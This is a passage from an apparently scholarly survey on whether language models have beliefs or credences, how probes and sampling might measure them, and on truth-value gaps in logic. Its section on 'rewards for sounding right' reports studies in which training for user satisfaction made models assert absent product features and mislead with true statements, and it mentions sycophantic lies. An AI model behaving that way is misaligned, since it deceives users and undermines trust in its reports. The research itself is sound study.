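The internal states of a pre-trained model are judged by a different standard. Training adjusts them to produce the right probabilities for the next token, so a state is correct if it helps to do that. This holds even if the model uses a representation of the world to make its predictions. A simple but inaccurate representation might capture the training text more efficiently than an accurate one, and its inaccuracy would then not be a fault. In the Great Wall example, a state that leads the model to give "visible" a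 probability of 0.7 is working as it should. These states are not beliefs, because falsehood alone does not make them defective.

Hofweber and colleagues also see no reason to require a pre-trained model to be logically coherent, because the texts it is trained on contradict one another. Their view makes it harder to justify searching such a model for beliefs with the consistency penalty of Burns and colleagues, because the penalty assumes that the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1.

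Hofweber and colleagues accept the argument only for pre-trained models, and they describe three ways in which a model's states could acquire truth as a standard. Human raters can reward truthful answers during post-training. A camera can make the states respond to the model's surroundings. Developers can also choose training text because it is true, though text that merely happens to be true is not enough. They conclude that models of these kinds "might well have beliefs". They leave open the objection that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and that a camera shows only how things look.

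This account has the odd consequence that only one of two networks with identical parameters might have beliefs, because its developers selected accurate text on purpose and the other's developers got the same text by luck. No probe could detect the difference. The argument is therefore about what a model's states are for, and those states could still match the facts very closely.

### Rewards for sounding right

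Hofweber and colleagues suggest that human feedback may give models a concern for truth, but DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that it makes them indifferent to truth. According to DeVilling, raters prefer full, polished answers and mark down those that admit uncertainty, so training on their preferences rewards models for sounding confident. For example, a model without access to shipping data will still tell a customer to expect a package in three to five business days. In October 2024, a commercial model asked for the time in Tokyo answered 3:47 pm, and admitted that it had no real-time data only after the user objected.

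DeVilling uses the term "structural indifference" for this and counts a statement as bullshit if the impression it makes, rather than the evidence for it, determines how firmly the speaker or system asserts it. The definition doesn't require intentions, and even a well-calibrated model can meet it. DeVilling imagines a model that has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", users get no warning about the 15 wrong answers. DeVilling proposes training raters to penalise unjustified assertions and reward appropriate uncertainty.

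DeVilling's claim that the signals used in this training do not encode truth at all is too strong. Raters can notice some errors, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses programs to check answers. The effect of post-training on a model's sensitivity to truth depends on what the training rewards, and a few exchanges with chatbots cannot show how large that effect is.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured the effect of one kind of reward. Their Bullshit Index compares a model's claims with its internal beliefs, which they estimate from the probabilities of its answers to multiple-choice questions. For each statement, $p$ is the estimated belief that it is true, and $y$ is 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if the model claims it is false:

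$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it claims are false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it affirms the first two and denies the other two, then $r = (0.8/0.4) \times 0.5 = 1$ and the index is 0. A systematic liar would reverse every claim, so $r$ would be −1, but the index would still be 0 because a liar's claims also depend on what the liar believes. If the model affirms one of the 0.9 statements and one of the 0.1 statements and denies the other two, $r$ is 0 and the index is 1. The index therefore separates lying from bullshitting, as Frankfurt does.

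The main experiment put small Llama models in the role of shopping assistants. The shopper wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's private information about the cheapest product listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or did not mention it. Liang and colleagues ran 1,200 scenarios under each condition, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified what the assistant claimed. These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B:

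| Assistant's information | Claims present, before | Claims present, after | Claims unknown, before | Claims unknown, after | Claims absent, before | Claims absent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 | 62.3 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 26.3 | 6.3 | 61.9 | 25.8 |

The training nearly eliminated the answer "unknown", even when it was correct. False claims that an absent feature was present also rose sharply. Even before the training, the model sometimes confused the two conditions, describing 26.3% of the absent features as unknown.

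The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. User satisfaction also rose, with 48% more responses getting the top rating. The model also did 57.8% more "paltering", which is using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. The estimated harm of paltering to shoppers' decisions nearly doubled.

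These figures come from small models and a reward that favoured pleasing the customer. On two broader sets of prompts, Liang and colleagues found that the four kinds of misleading language they counted increased by only about 4% to 10%. People often disagreed about which responses counted as bullshit, although the language model used as a judge matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time.

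The experiment gives limited support to the claim that language models are indifferent to truth by nature. The index makes sense only if a model has something like beliefs for its claims to match or ignore. Before the extra training, Llama's claims matched the information it had fairly well. Training with a particular reward weakened that connection, which could not have happened if the model had already been completely indifferent. However, the information was in the model's prompt, so the test measures how faithfully the model reported what it had read, not whether it tracked facts about the world by itself.

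### Whether a chatbot can be indifferent

Replying to Hicks and colleagues, Fisher denies that a system without a mind can be an indifferent speaker. They treat indifference as the lack of any attitude to the truth, but Fisher suggests that it may itself be an attitude, which a mindless system could not have. Even if lacking an attitude is enough for indifference, a bullshitter has to *say* something, and saying normally requires intentions. Stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi" without saying anything. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it may not be a speaker.

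Hicks and colleagues anticipate a similar objection, that rocks don't care about truth either. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like meaningful speech. Fisher agrees that this difference matters and defines "mindless bullshitting", without referring to mental states, as answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true or false. In Fisher's view, language models do this by default when they generate one word after another without a check.

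Fisher also argues that language models could work differently. A system could compare a draft answer with online sources, retrieve the answer from a document, or pass a calculation to other software. When Fisher repeated the question about John Major's pond in November 2023, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of such an incident, though other users continued to get invented stories. A checked answer is not bullshit by Fisher's definition, even if the source is poor and the answer is wrong. Hicks and colleagues are less hopeful about such fixes, because they think a model would use a database only to make its text more convincing.

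Fisher's definition assumes that ordinary text generation involves no assessment of truth. Marks and Tegmark's experiments cast some doubt on this, because shifting models' activations along a truth direction changed their verdicts. If a model's answer depends on an internal distinction between true and false statements, some kind of assessment may take place without any external check.

Other replies question whether the label is useful. In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that the charge has implausible implications and that the rhetoric is counterproductive in education. Routledge also draws on philosophical theories of function, which matter because Hicks and colleagues hold that ChatGPT's function is to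 imitate human speech. Under one of these theories, published by Larry Wright in 1973, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. By that standard, if companies maintain chatbots partly because people rely on their correct answers, giving correct answers could also be part of a chatbot's function.

### Tracking truth in order to predict text

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a language model's output is a prediction about tokens. They argue that its internal mechanisms could still be sensitive to truth, because distinguishing true statements from false ones may be a good way to predict tokens.

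Their analogy is an investor who cares only about profit. Decision theory describes the choice between actions with two ingredients, a probability $P(s)$ for each possible state of the world and a utility $U(a,s)$ for the result of action $a$ in that state:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

A system rewarded in training only for predicting text may still need to keep track of facts, just as an investor who wants only money needs accurate beliefs about companies. Suppose a share will gain the investor $10 if the company does well and lose $20 if it does badly. Buying it makes money on average only if the probability of the company doing well is above two thirds, so the investor needs an accurate belief about how likely that is.

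The Great Wall example changes if the passages contain clues to their reliability. Suppose astronomy textbooks mostly deny that the wall is visible from the Moon, while collections of trivia mostly assert it. A model that distinguishes accurate from inaccurate sources will then do better than one that gives "visible" a probability of 0.7 everywhere. Ravfogel and colleagues showed in their calculation that the size of this advantage depends on the mix of true and false text.

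Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that the pressure always favours truth. They cite models of evolution in which misperceiving the rewards of an interaction is an advantage, and others in which there is no advantage in learning from the environment at all. They therefore argue that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

This reply works against Shanahan's claim that a text predictor cannot be sensitive to truth, but it does not refute the argument that Hofweber and colleagues discuss. They allow that an accurate representation of the world may help a model to predict text, but they deny that being useful makes the representation a belief. The investor's belief about the company is defective if it is false, even if it makes money, whereas a false state that improves a base model's predictions is not defective.

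But human beliefs also serve other goals, so serving another goal cannot be enough to rule out belief. Levinstein and Herrmann mention the common view that evolution favours accurate beliefs because they help organisms act successfully. If human mental states came to have truth as their standard in this way, pre-training might give a model's states the same standard wherever accuracy makes them useful. Hofweber and colleagues say it is unclear exactly what a state needs to have truth as its standard.

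Levinstein and Herrmann leave open another objection, that a model could keep track of something useful for prediction without having internal states that can be true or false. To make progress, they propose identifying the hidden variables that a model uses to predict text and working out which, if any, amount to a model of the world.

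## The view that model beliefs cannot yet be measured

If it is an empirical question whether language models have beliefs, researchers need a way to measure them. Keeling and Street doubt that anyone has such a method yet. They argue that researchers who call a model "70% confident" mean it literally. In their view, models plausibly have credences, but this is unproven, and the usual methods may fail to detect credences even if models have them.

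### What "70% confident" means

Researchers use the phrase for claims about film directors, so reading it as shorthand for a probability about text would be too narrow, since that would cover only claims that one token follows another. The phrase could also mean that a model can be made to produce a useful, well-calibrated number, whatever happens inside it. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers want honest models, and that these researchers worry a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real degree of confidence that its number might fail to match. The more recent *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the term literally, defining a model's confidence in an answer as its credence that the answer is correct.

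The claim that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is hard to establish if taken literally. It means that models have the same kind of mental state as people, one that helps to cause behaviour. One argument for the claim is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated space with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Credences about the layout would explain this, but statistical patterns in language might explain it too.

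Keeling and Street accept that probes find information about truth inside models, but they don't think this shows that probes measure beliefs. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could predict truth from those desires. And even a state that resembled belief might not come in degrees.

### Three methods and one film

When a researcher asks how confident a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the sampled reply may be "75%" in one run and "90%" in the next. At most one of these can be the model's credence. Models also learn to imitate human writing, so they would produce such reports even if they had no credences.

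Asking many times and counting the answers reduces the element of chance, but the counts depend on the software's settings. One setting is the temperature $T$, which divides the scores $z_i$ before the software converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at $T = 1$ a model names Fincher with probability 0.40, Sofia Coppola with 0.35 and Quentin Tarantino with 0.25, and that each name is one token. At $T = 0.1$ the same scores give Fincher 0.79. Top-p sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, only Fincher is left and every answer names him. Sampled agreement rises from 40% to 79% to 100%, although the model has not changed.

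Keeling and Street suggest avoiding this distortion by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. The counts then reflect the probabilities the model learned. But Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would make a credence show up reliably in those counts.

Reading the output probabilities directly avoids sampling, but those probabilities belong to tokens, while a credence belongs to a proposition. Researchers need a rule to get from one to the other. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model gives "Yes" 0.62, other words of agreement 0.08, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.08. Keeling and Street reject three rules:

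- Taking the probability of "Yes" gives 0.62, but ignores "Sure" and "Absolutely".
- Adding all words of agreement gives 0.70, but irrelevant words such as "triangle" then lower the model's supposed confidence in Fincher.
- Dividing agreement by agreement plus disagreement gives 0.70/0.80, or 0.875, but ignores "Probably".

"Probably" expresses an attitude to the claim just as "Yes" does, so there is no good reason to leave it out. It is also unclear how to combine a 12% probability of "Probably" with the degree of confidence the word itself expresses. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can change all of these numbers.

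Hofweber and colleagues defend the third rule as a definition of credence for models that have beliefs. They deliberately leave out hedged answers because, in their view, "I am quite sure that Fincher directed it" combines agreement with a comment on the speaker's own state, and researchers should be able to check that comment against the credence. This works for "quite sure", but an answer with "probably" contains no plain agreement that can be separated from the hedge. They also concede that their definition fails for a model that has learned to lie, yet detecting lies is one of the main reasons to measure beliefs.

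### Probes that detect something else

A probe bypasses the model's answers. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probe methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues on LLaMA 30B, a model with 33 billion parameters. They trained probes on Azaria and Mitchell's labelled sentences, which contained almost no negations. They then tested the probes on new sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would give about 50%. These are the accuracies in per cent:

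| Test sentences | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

The extra training included the affirmative versions of the test sentences and negated sentences on the other topic. It raised accuracy at every layer, in one case by about 23 percentage points, but the best result was only 62.9%.

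The method of Burns and colleagues, which uses no labels, did no better. Its accuracy on pairs made up of a sentence and its negation was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect "not". Such a probe keeps both of the method's penalties low, because its two outputs add up to about 1 and one is close to 0. Levinstein and Herrmann add that training a probe on these penalties cannot recover a credence. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the probe towards extreme values however unsure the model may be.

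They compare the problem to training a classifier to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise grass and sand, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. Truth is harder to isolate because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, which excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal". Among these statements, the true ones are largely the same as the ones that are commonly believed, easy to check online or accepted by scientists.

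Requiring probabilities to be consistent does not solve this. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \land P) + \Pr(\lnot x \lor \lnot P) = 1$$

The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed therefore obeys the same rule as the probability that it is true.

Later work by Bürger and colleagues and by Poulis and colleagues largely overcame the problem with negation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks how much of Marks and Tegmark's success could be due to wording alone. A classifier given only the words of number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, compared with 0.97 for probes on the 13B and 70B models.

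Wording mattered more when the training sentences used "larger than" and the test sentences used "smaller than". The word-based classifier scored 0.00, the 13B probe 0.07 and the 70B probe 0.55. Even where a probe clearly responds to more than wording, it may be detecting what people commonly believe.

### Four standards for a belief

A year after these tests, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four standards for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

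*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. People attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, which mostly false beliefs would not do. The model need not be right about everything. Someone interpreting an unknown language likewise starts by assuming that its speakers know whether it is raining, but not that they understand monetary policy.

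*Coherence* means that the state is consistent with the rules of logic and probability. For example, it should assign the same truth value to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

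*Uniformity* means that one method of reading the state works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity for practical reasons, since researchers most want to know a model's beliefs on subjects where they lack the answers needed to train a probe.

*Use* means that the state guides what the model produces. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should give worse advice, such as to take a newspaper instead.

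A state can meet one standard and fail another. *JevBench* (2026), a test of coherence, includes a reference model that ignores the question and gives every possible answer the same probability. This model scores 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, but its accuracy is no better than chance.

A probe may also turn a model's activations into accurate verdicts even if those verdicts play no part in what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a similar case, in which a forecaster has an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster gets accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe these forecasts or act on them when he buys shares.

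Recent evidence on these standards is mixed. On uniformity, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transfer well between five types of truth but fail to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. The transfer is worse in chat models than in base models, which suggests that post-training separates this kind of lying from other falsehoods. Training a probe on all the types together still produces a direction that works for all of them.

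In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) provide evidence for coherence. They applied probes with the labels "true", "false" and "neither" to 12 models. The resulting probabilities were rarely perfectly coherent, but the median correction needed was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject.

Dies and colleagues also measured how well each belief held up when combined with other statements that the model did not reject. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the belief about Oslo more fragile. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the fragile ones shifted more when the model was repeatedly challenged in conversation, in 83.3% of combinations of model and subject. This links the probes' readings to behaviour,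 but it does not show that the models use the states the probes read. They also interpret "neither" as suspended belief, which does not distinguish being unsure whether a statement is true from judging that it has no truth value.

### Inferring beliefs from decisions

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside models partly because they consider a model's behaviour too limited to reveal its beliefs. Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model's decisions can reveal quite a lot about its beliefs.

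Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test the standard of use from models' outputs alone. They gave four models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about the patient, knowing its decision as well should not help predict the true diagnosis.

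The decision carried extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Including it reduced the prediction error modestly for two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, by 5% to 6% on average, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues warn that passing their tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too.

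Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a single number can explain many different responses. Their 1,500 cases concerned screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they put 16 questions to a model, including requests for probabilities, practical decisions and bets. They assumed that one hidden degree of belief $z$ lay behind all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the chance of choosing "yes" ($a_j = 1$) is given by

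$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j=1 \mid z)}{\Pr(a_j=0 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine the level of belief at which the model switches from "no" to "yes" and how sharply it does so. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, for instance, is worth taking when $z$ is above one third.

Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often required a higher probability before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet.

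This is the best evidence against suspending judgement, at least if having a belief means behaving predictably as though one had it. It does not show that models have credences in Keeling and Street's sense, because the number that predicts the answers need not correspond to any state that causes them. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether it does.

Their results also suggest that a measured belief may belong to one run of a model rather than to the model in general. They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning came before.

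### Whether human beliefs are easier to measure

Many of these doubts also apply to people. Nobody observes a person's credences directly, and people's answers change with the wording of a question. According to Yamin and colleagues, reviews of research on human beliefs say that checking measurements of belief is difficult and arguably ill-posed, partly because asking about a belief can change it. Researchers therefore often judge a method by how well the beliefs it finds predict what people do. Keeling and Street themselves suggest that a credence disposes a person to report a number close to it, not exactly equal.

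The comparison shows that noisy or inconsistent answers alone do not rule out credences in models. Models are easier to study in some respects, because researchers can inspect and alter their activations, or ask a second question in a new conversation so that the first does not influence the answer.

But some methods for measuring people's beliefs do not work for models. One example from Herrmann and Levinstein is to pay people more for a better Brier score. Misreporting a credence worsens the expected score, so people can expect to earn the most by reporting truthfully. A model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether the model would care about it.

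People also have similar brains and a common evolutionary history, so it is reasonable to assume that others mean roughly the same thing by "I'm fairly sure". A model's reports lack that support, and its training on human text could also explain them. The comparison with people therefore justifies testing models' beliefs by their choices, as Smolin and Wilder do, but not taking models' reports at face value. Even Smolin and Wilder's test covers only yes-or-no questions. A single number between 0 and 1 cannot show whether a model is unsure of a fact or treats the question as having no correct answer.

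## False, unknown and indeterminate statements, and the confidence each deserves

A statement known to be false deserves a credence close to 0. An unknown statement deserves whatever credence fits the evidence, such as 0.5 for "the number of coins in the Trevi Fountain was even", and its denial deserves 1 minus that credence. If no fact settles whether a statement is true, the right credence is much less clear. Philosophers disagree about what it is, and about which statements, if any, are of this kind.

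The main candidates for statements that are neither true nor false are statements about things that do not exist, statements that apply a vague word to a borderline case, some predictions, and sentences that deny their own truth. Another candidate is a plural sentence such as "the patients improved" when only some of them did.

### Statements about things that do not exist

Russell (1905) says in *On Denoting* that "The king of France is bald" is "plainly false". In his analysis, the phrase "the king of France" does not stand for anyone. The whole sentence claims that there is exactly one king of France and that he is bald, and the first part is false because France has no king.

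Russell also had to explain the denial. By the law of excluded middle, the king is either bald or not bald, yet he appears neither on a list of bald things nor on a list of things that are not bald. Followers of Hegel, Russell joked, "will probably conclude that he wears a wig". His own solution is that "The king of France is not bald" has two readings:

- "There is exactly one king of France, and he is not bald" is false.
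- "It is not the case that there is exactly one king of France and he is bald" is true.

Only the second contradicts the original sentence, so one of the two is true and bivalence survives.

Frege had already taken a different view in 1892. In *Sense and Reference* (English translation, 1948), he wrote that a sentence about Odysseus being put ashore at Ithaca while asleep has a meaning but is neither true nor false if the name "Odysseus" refers to nobody. Strawson used this idea against Russell in *On Referring* (1950). Cohen (2008) explains that Strawson distinguishes a sentence from its use on a particular occasion. Someone could have used "The king of France is bald" in 1700 to say something true or false about Louis XIV, but anyone who uses it today says nothing true or false.

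On this view, the sentence presupposes that there is a king. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives Strawson's definition, by which one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. A common test is whether the implication remains when the sentence is negated. "Mary has not stopped smoking" still suggests that she used to smoke, but not that she has given it up. Names carry presuppositions too. Rumfitt's *Presupposition* (1998) gives the example "Kepler died in misery", which presupposes that Kepler existed.

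The test has exceptions, since someone can truthfully say, "The king of France did not open the exhibition, because France has no king." Defenders of truth-value gaps can answer that "not" has a second meaning, which makes the negation of a neither-true-nor-false statement true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that linguists have found no language with separate words for the two meanings. Whether a statement seems to lack a truth value also depends on the example. PhilPapers' *Presuppositional Account of Descriptions* points out that "The King of France is sitting in that chair" is a much less convincing case. Anyone can see that he isn't in the chair.

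Robert Stalnaker argued in the 1970s that speakers presuppose things and that sentences need not. If a speaker wrongly takes for granted that France has a king, the conversation has gone wrong, but the sentence may still be true or false. Russell thought Strawson was only proposing a different use of the word "false", according to Tensmeyer's *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* (2012). Russell and Strawson agree that the sentence about the king is not true, but Russell can count its denial as true and Strawson cannot, which affects how much confidence the denial deserves.

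### Borderline cases of vague words

A one-day-old human is a child. If someone is a child on one day, it seems they must still be a child the next day. Repeating this step 36,499 times leads to the conclusion that a hundred-year-old is a child. The obvious response is to reject the step, but in classical logic that means accepting that childhood has a last day.

According to Timothy Williamson, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness explains why they would be unknowable. A boundary depends on how a great many speakers use the word, and this dependence is as hard to trace as the causes of next year's weather. Someone who correctly called a person a child just before the boundary would be right only by luck, which is not knowledge. If Williamson is right, a borderline statement is true or false, and it is merely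 unknown which. This would hold for "Mary has many siblings" even if everyone knew how many she had and was still unsure whether that counted as "many".

Those who believe in truth-value gaps say instead that borderline statements are neither true nor false. This avoids a sharp line between children and everyone else, but it seems to require two other lines, one where the borderline cases begin and one where they end. If those lines are blurred too, it is sometimes unclear whether a case is borderline, and so unclear which statements are neither true nor false.

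Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, finds Williamson's position "beyond belief" because it blurs a distinction that matters in science, between facts nobody can learn and questions with no fact to learn. Physics may imply that nobody can ever learn certain details about the inside of a black hole, but there is still a fact about them. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events are absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. Field thinks that asking whether a borderline rich person is rich is nothing like asking about the inside of a black hole.

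Field's other examples show that indeterminacy extends beyond words like "rich" and "child". Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, which are almost perfectly correlated on the Earth's surface. If an object on the Moon has more mass but less weight than an object on Earth, the pre-Newtonian use of "heavier than" does not settle which is heavier.

### Tomorrow's sea battle and the liar

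Aristotle considered the prediction that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. On a standard interpretation, it is already true that there will or will not be a battle, but neither "there will be a battle" nor "there will not be a battle" is true or false today. Williams (2008), in *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future*, describes modern theories with the same result. If time branches, and ships fight on some branches but not on others, there is no single tomorrow to make the prediction true or false. In 1970 Richmond Thomason proposed that a prediction is true if it holds on every branch, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither.

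Other philosophers deny the gap. C. W. A. Whitaker reads Aristotle as saying that the prediction is already true or false, although it is not yet settled which. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron defend a modern view of this kind. People who test language models' predictions can avoid the dispute by waiting a day, because everyone agrees on the truth value once the ships have fought or stayed in port.

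The passage of time can't settle whether the liar sentence, "This sentence is false," is true. If it is true, it is false, as it says. If it is false, what it says is correct, so it is true. In 1975 Saul Kripke published a theory of truth in which such sentences have no truth value. But "This sentence is not true" is still a problem. If it has no truth value, it is not true, which is what it says, so it seems to be true. Graham Priest argues instead that the liar sentence is both true and false. To allow this, he uses a logic in which one contradiction does not imply every other statement.

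### Two ways to combine gaps

Statements that are neither true nor false can be parts of longer statements, so a theory of them needs rules for "not", "and" and "or". The logician Stephen Kleene proposed that a longer statement is true or false whenever its true or false parts are enough to determine which.

| A | not-A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| neither | neither |
| false | true |

| A and B | B true | B neither | B false |
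|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | neither | false |
| **A neither** | neither | neither | false |
| **A false** | false | false | false |

| A or B | B true | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | true | true |
| **A neither** | true | neither | neither |
| **A false** | true | neither | false |

If true statements have the value 1, false statements 0 and statements that are neither ½, then "not" subtracts a statement's value from 1, "and" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher.

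These are Kleene's "strong" tables. In his "weak" tables, a compound has a gap if any of its parts does. For example, the strong tables make "Either France has no king or the king of France is bald" true, as it seems to be, because its first half is true. The weak tables make it neither true nor false, because its second half has a gap.

But under the strong tables, if "Harry is bald" is neither true nor false, so is "Harry is bald or Harry is not bald", which many people consider true however much hair Harry has.

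Supervaluation avoids this. It considers every acceptable way of making the unclear words precise, called sharpenings. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, illustrate the idea with a nineteenth-century court case. An inspector of fish oil in New York demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil, and the defendant replied that whales are not fish. The court sided with the inspector and the everyday meaning of "fish". If both meanings are acceptable, the results are as follows, where p is "Whale oil is fish oil":

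| | "Fish" includes whales | "Fish" excludes whales | Supervaluation | Kleene's strong tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | neither | neither |
| not p | false | true | neither | neither |
| p or not p | true | true | true | neither |
| p and not p | false | false | false | neither |

Supervaluation therefore keeps the law of excluded middle and gives up bivalence, as Aristotle seems to do for the sea battle. The drawback is that an "or" statement can be true even though neither half is true. Similarly, "There is a last day of childhood" is true because every sharpening of "child" gives childhood a last day, although it isn't true of any particular day that it is the last. Critics doubt that people who accept this sentence can still deny that childhood has a sharp boundary.

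List and colleagues also study rules that combine the verdicts of several sharpenings into one overall verdict on each statement. The rule must work for every possible set of classical verdicts, preserve unanimous verdicts, and determine the overall verdict on each statement only from the sharpenings' verdicts on that statement. They show that if the overall verdicts must also obey classical logic, and so avoid gaps, the rule must copy one sharpening and ignore the rest. This matches Williamson's view that one sharpening is correct and nobody knows which.

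### A sentence with invented names

"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" contains two invented names, like the sentences that some experimenters give to language models. Russell would first replace the names with descriptions, as he does with "Apollo". The sentence then means that there is exactly one city called Staakess and exactly one place called Marbate, and that the first is in the second. There is no such city, so the sentence is false.

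For Strawson, the sentence presupposes that Staakess and Marbate exist. They don't, so it is neither true nor false, which is called a truth-value gap. The truth value of a longer sentence containing it depends on the rules for combining gaps. Bas van Fraassen, who introduced supervaluation in 1966, applied it to names that refer to nothing by considering the truth values the sentence could have had if the names did refer to something.

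| Theory | The sentence | Its denial | "Staakess is in Marbate or it is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, with "not" applied to the whole claim | false | true | true |
| Russell, with "not" applied only to the location | false | false | false |
| Strawson, with Kleene's strong tables | neither | neither | neither |
| Strawson, with supervaluation | neither | neither | true |

For a reader who has never heard of Staakess, it might be a small town in a region they don't know, so the sentence is merely unknown to them. On Strawson's view, such a reader doesn't know whether the sentence has a truth value, let alone which one.

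A language model is in the same position if its training text contained neither name. It cannot tell from the sentence alone whether the names are invented or just rare, so "I don't know" would accurately report its information. To justify answering "neither", it would have to conclude that the names refer to nothing and apply Strawson's view. If it applied Russell's view instead, it would answer "false".

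### Credences that sum to less than 1

In ordinary probability theory, the credences in any statement A and its denial obey

$$P(A) + P(\text{not-}A) = P(A \text{ or not-}A) + P(A \text{ and not-}A)$$

In classical logic, "A or not-A" is certain and "A and not-A" is impossible, so their credences are 1 and 0. The credences in A and in not-A must add up to the same total, which is 1.

Now suppose that someone doubts the law of excluded middle for borderline cases but still rejects every contradiction. Their credence in "A and not-A" is 0, but their credence in "A or not-A" is less than 1. The equation then becomes

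$$P(A) + P(\text{not-}A) = P(A \text{ or not-}A) < 1$$

The blog post *Paracompleteness and credences in contradictions* (Williams, 2008) discusses a view like Field's, on which the natural credence in "A or not-A" is 0 for someone certain that A is indeterminate. The post concludes that this person's credences in A and in not-A must also be 0, since credences cannot be negative.

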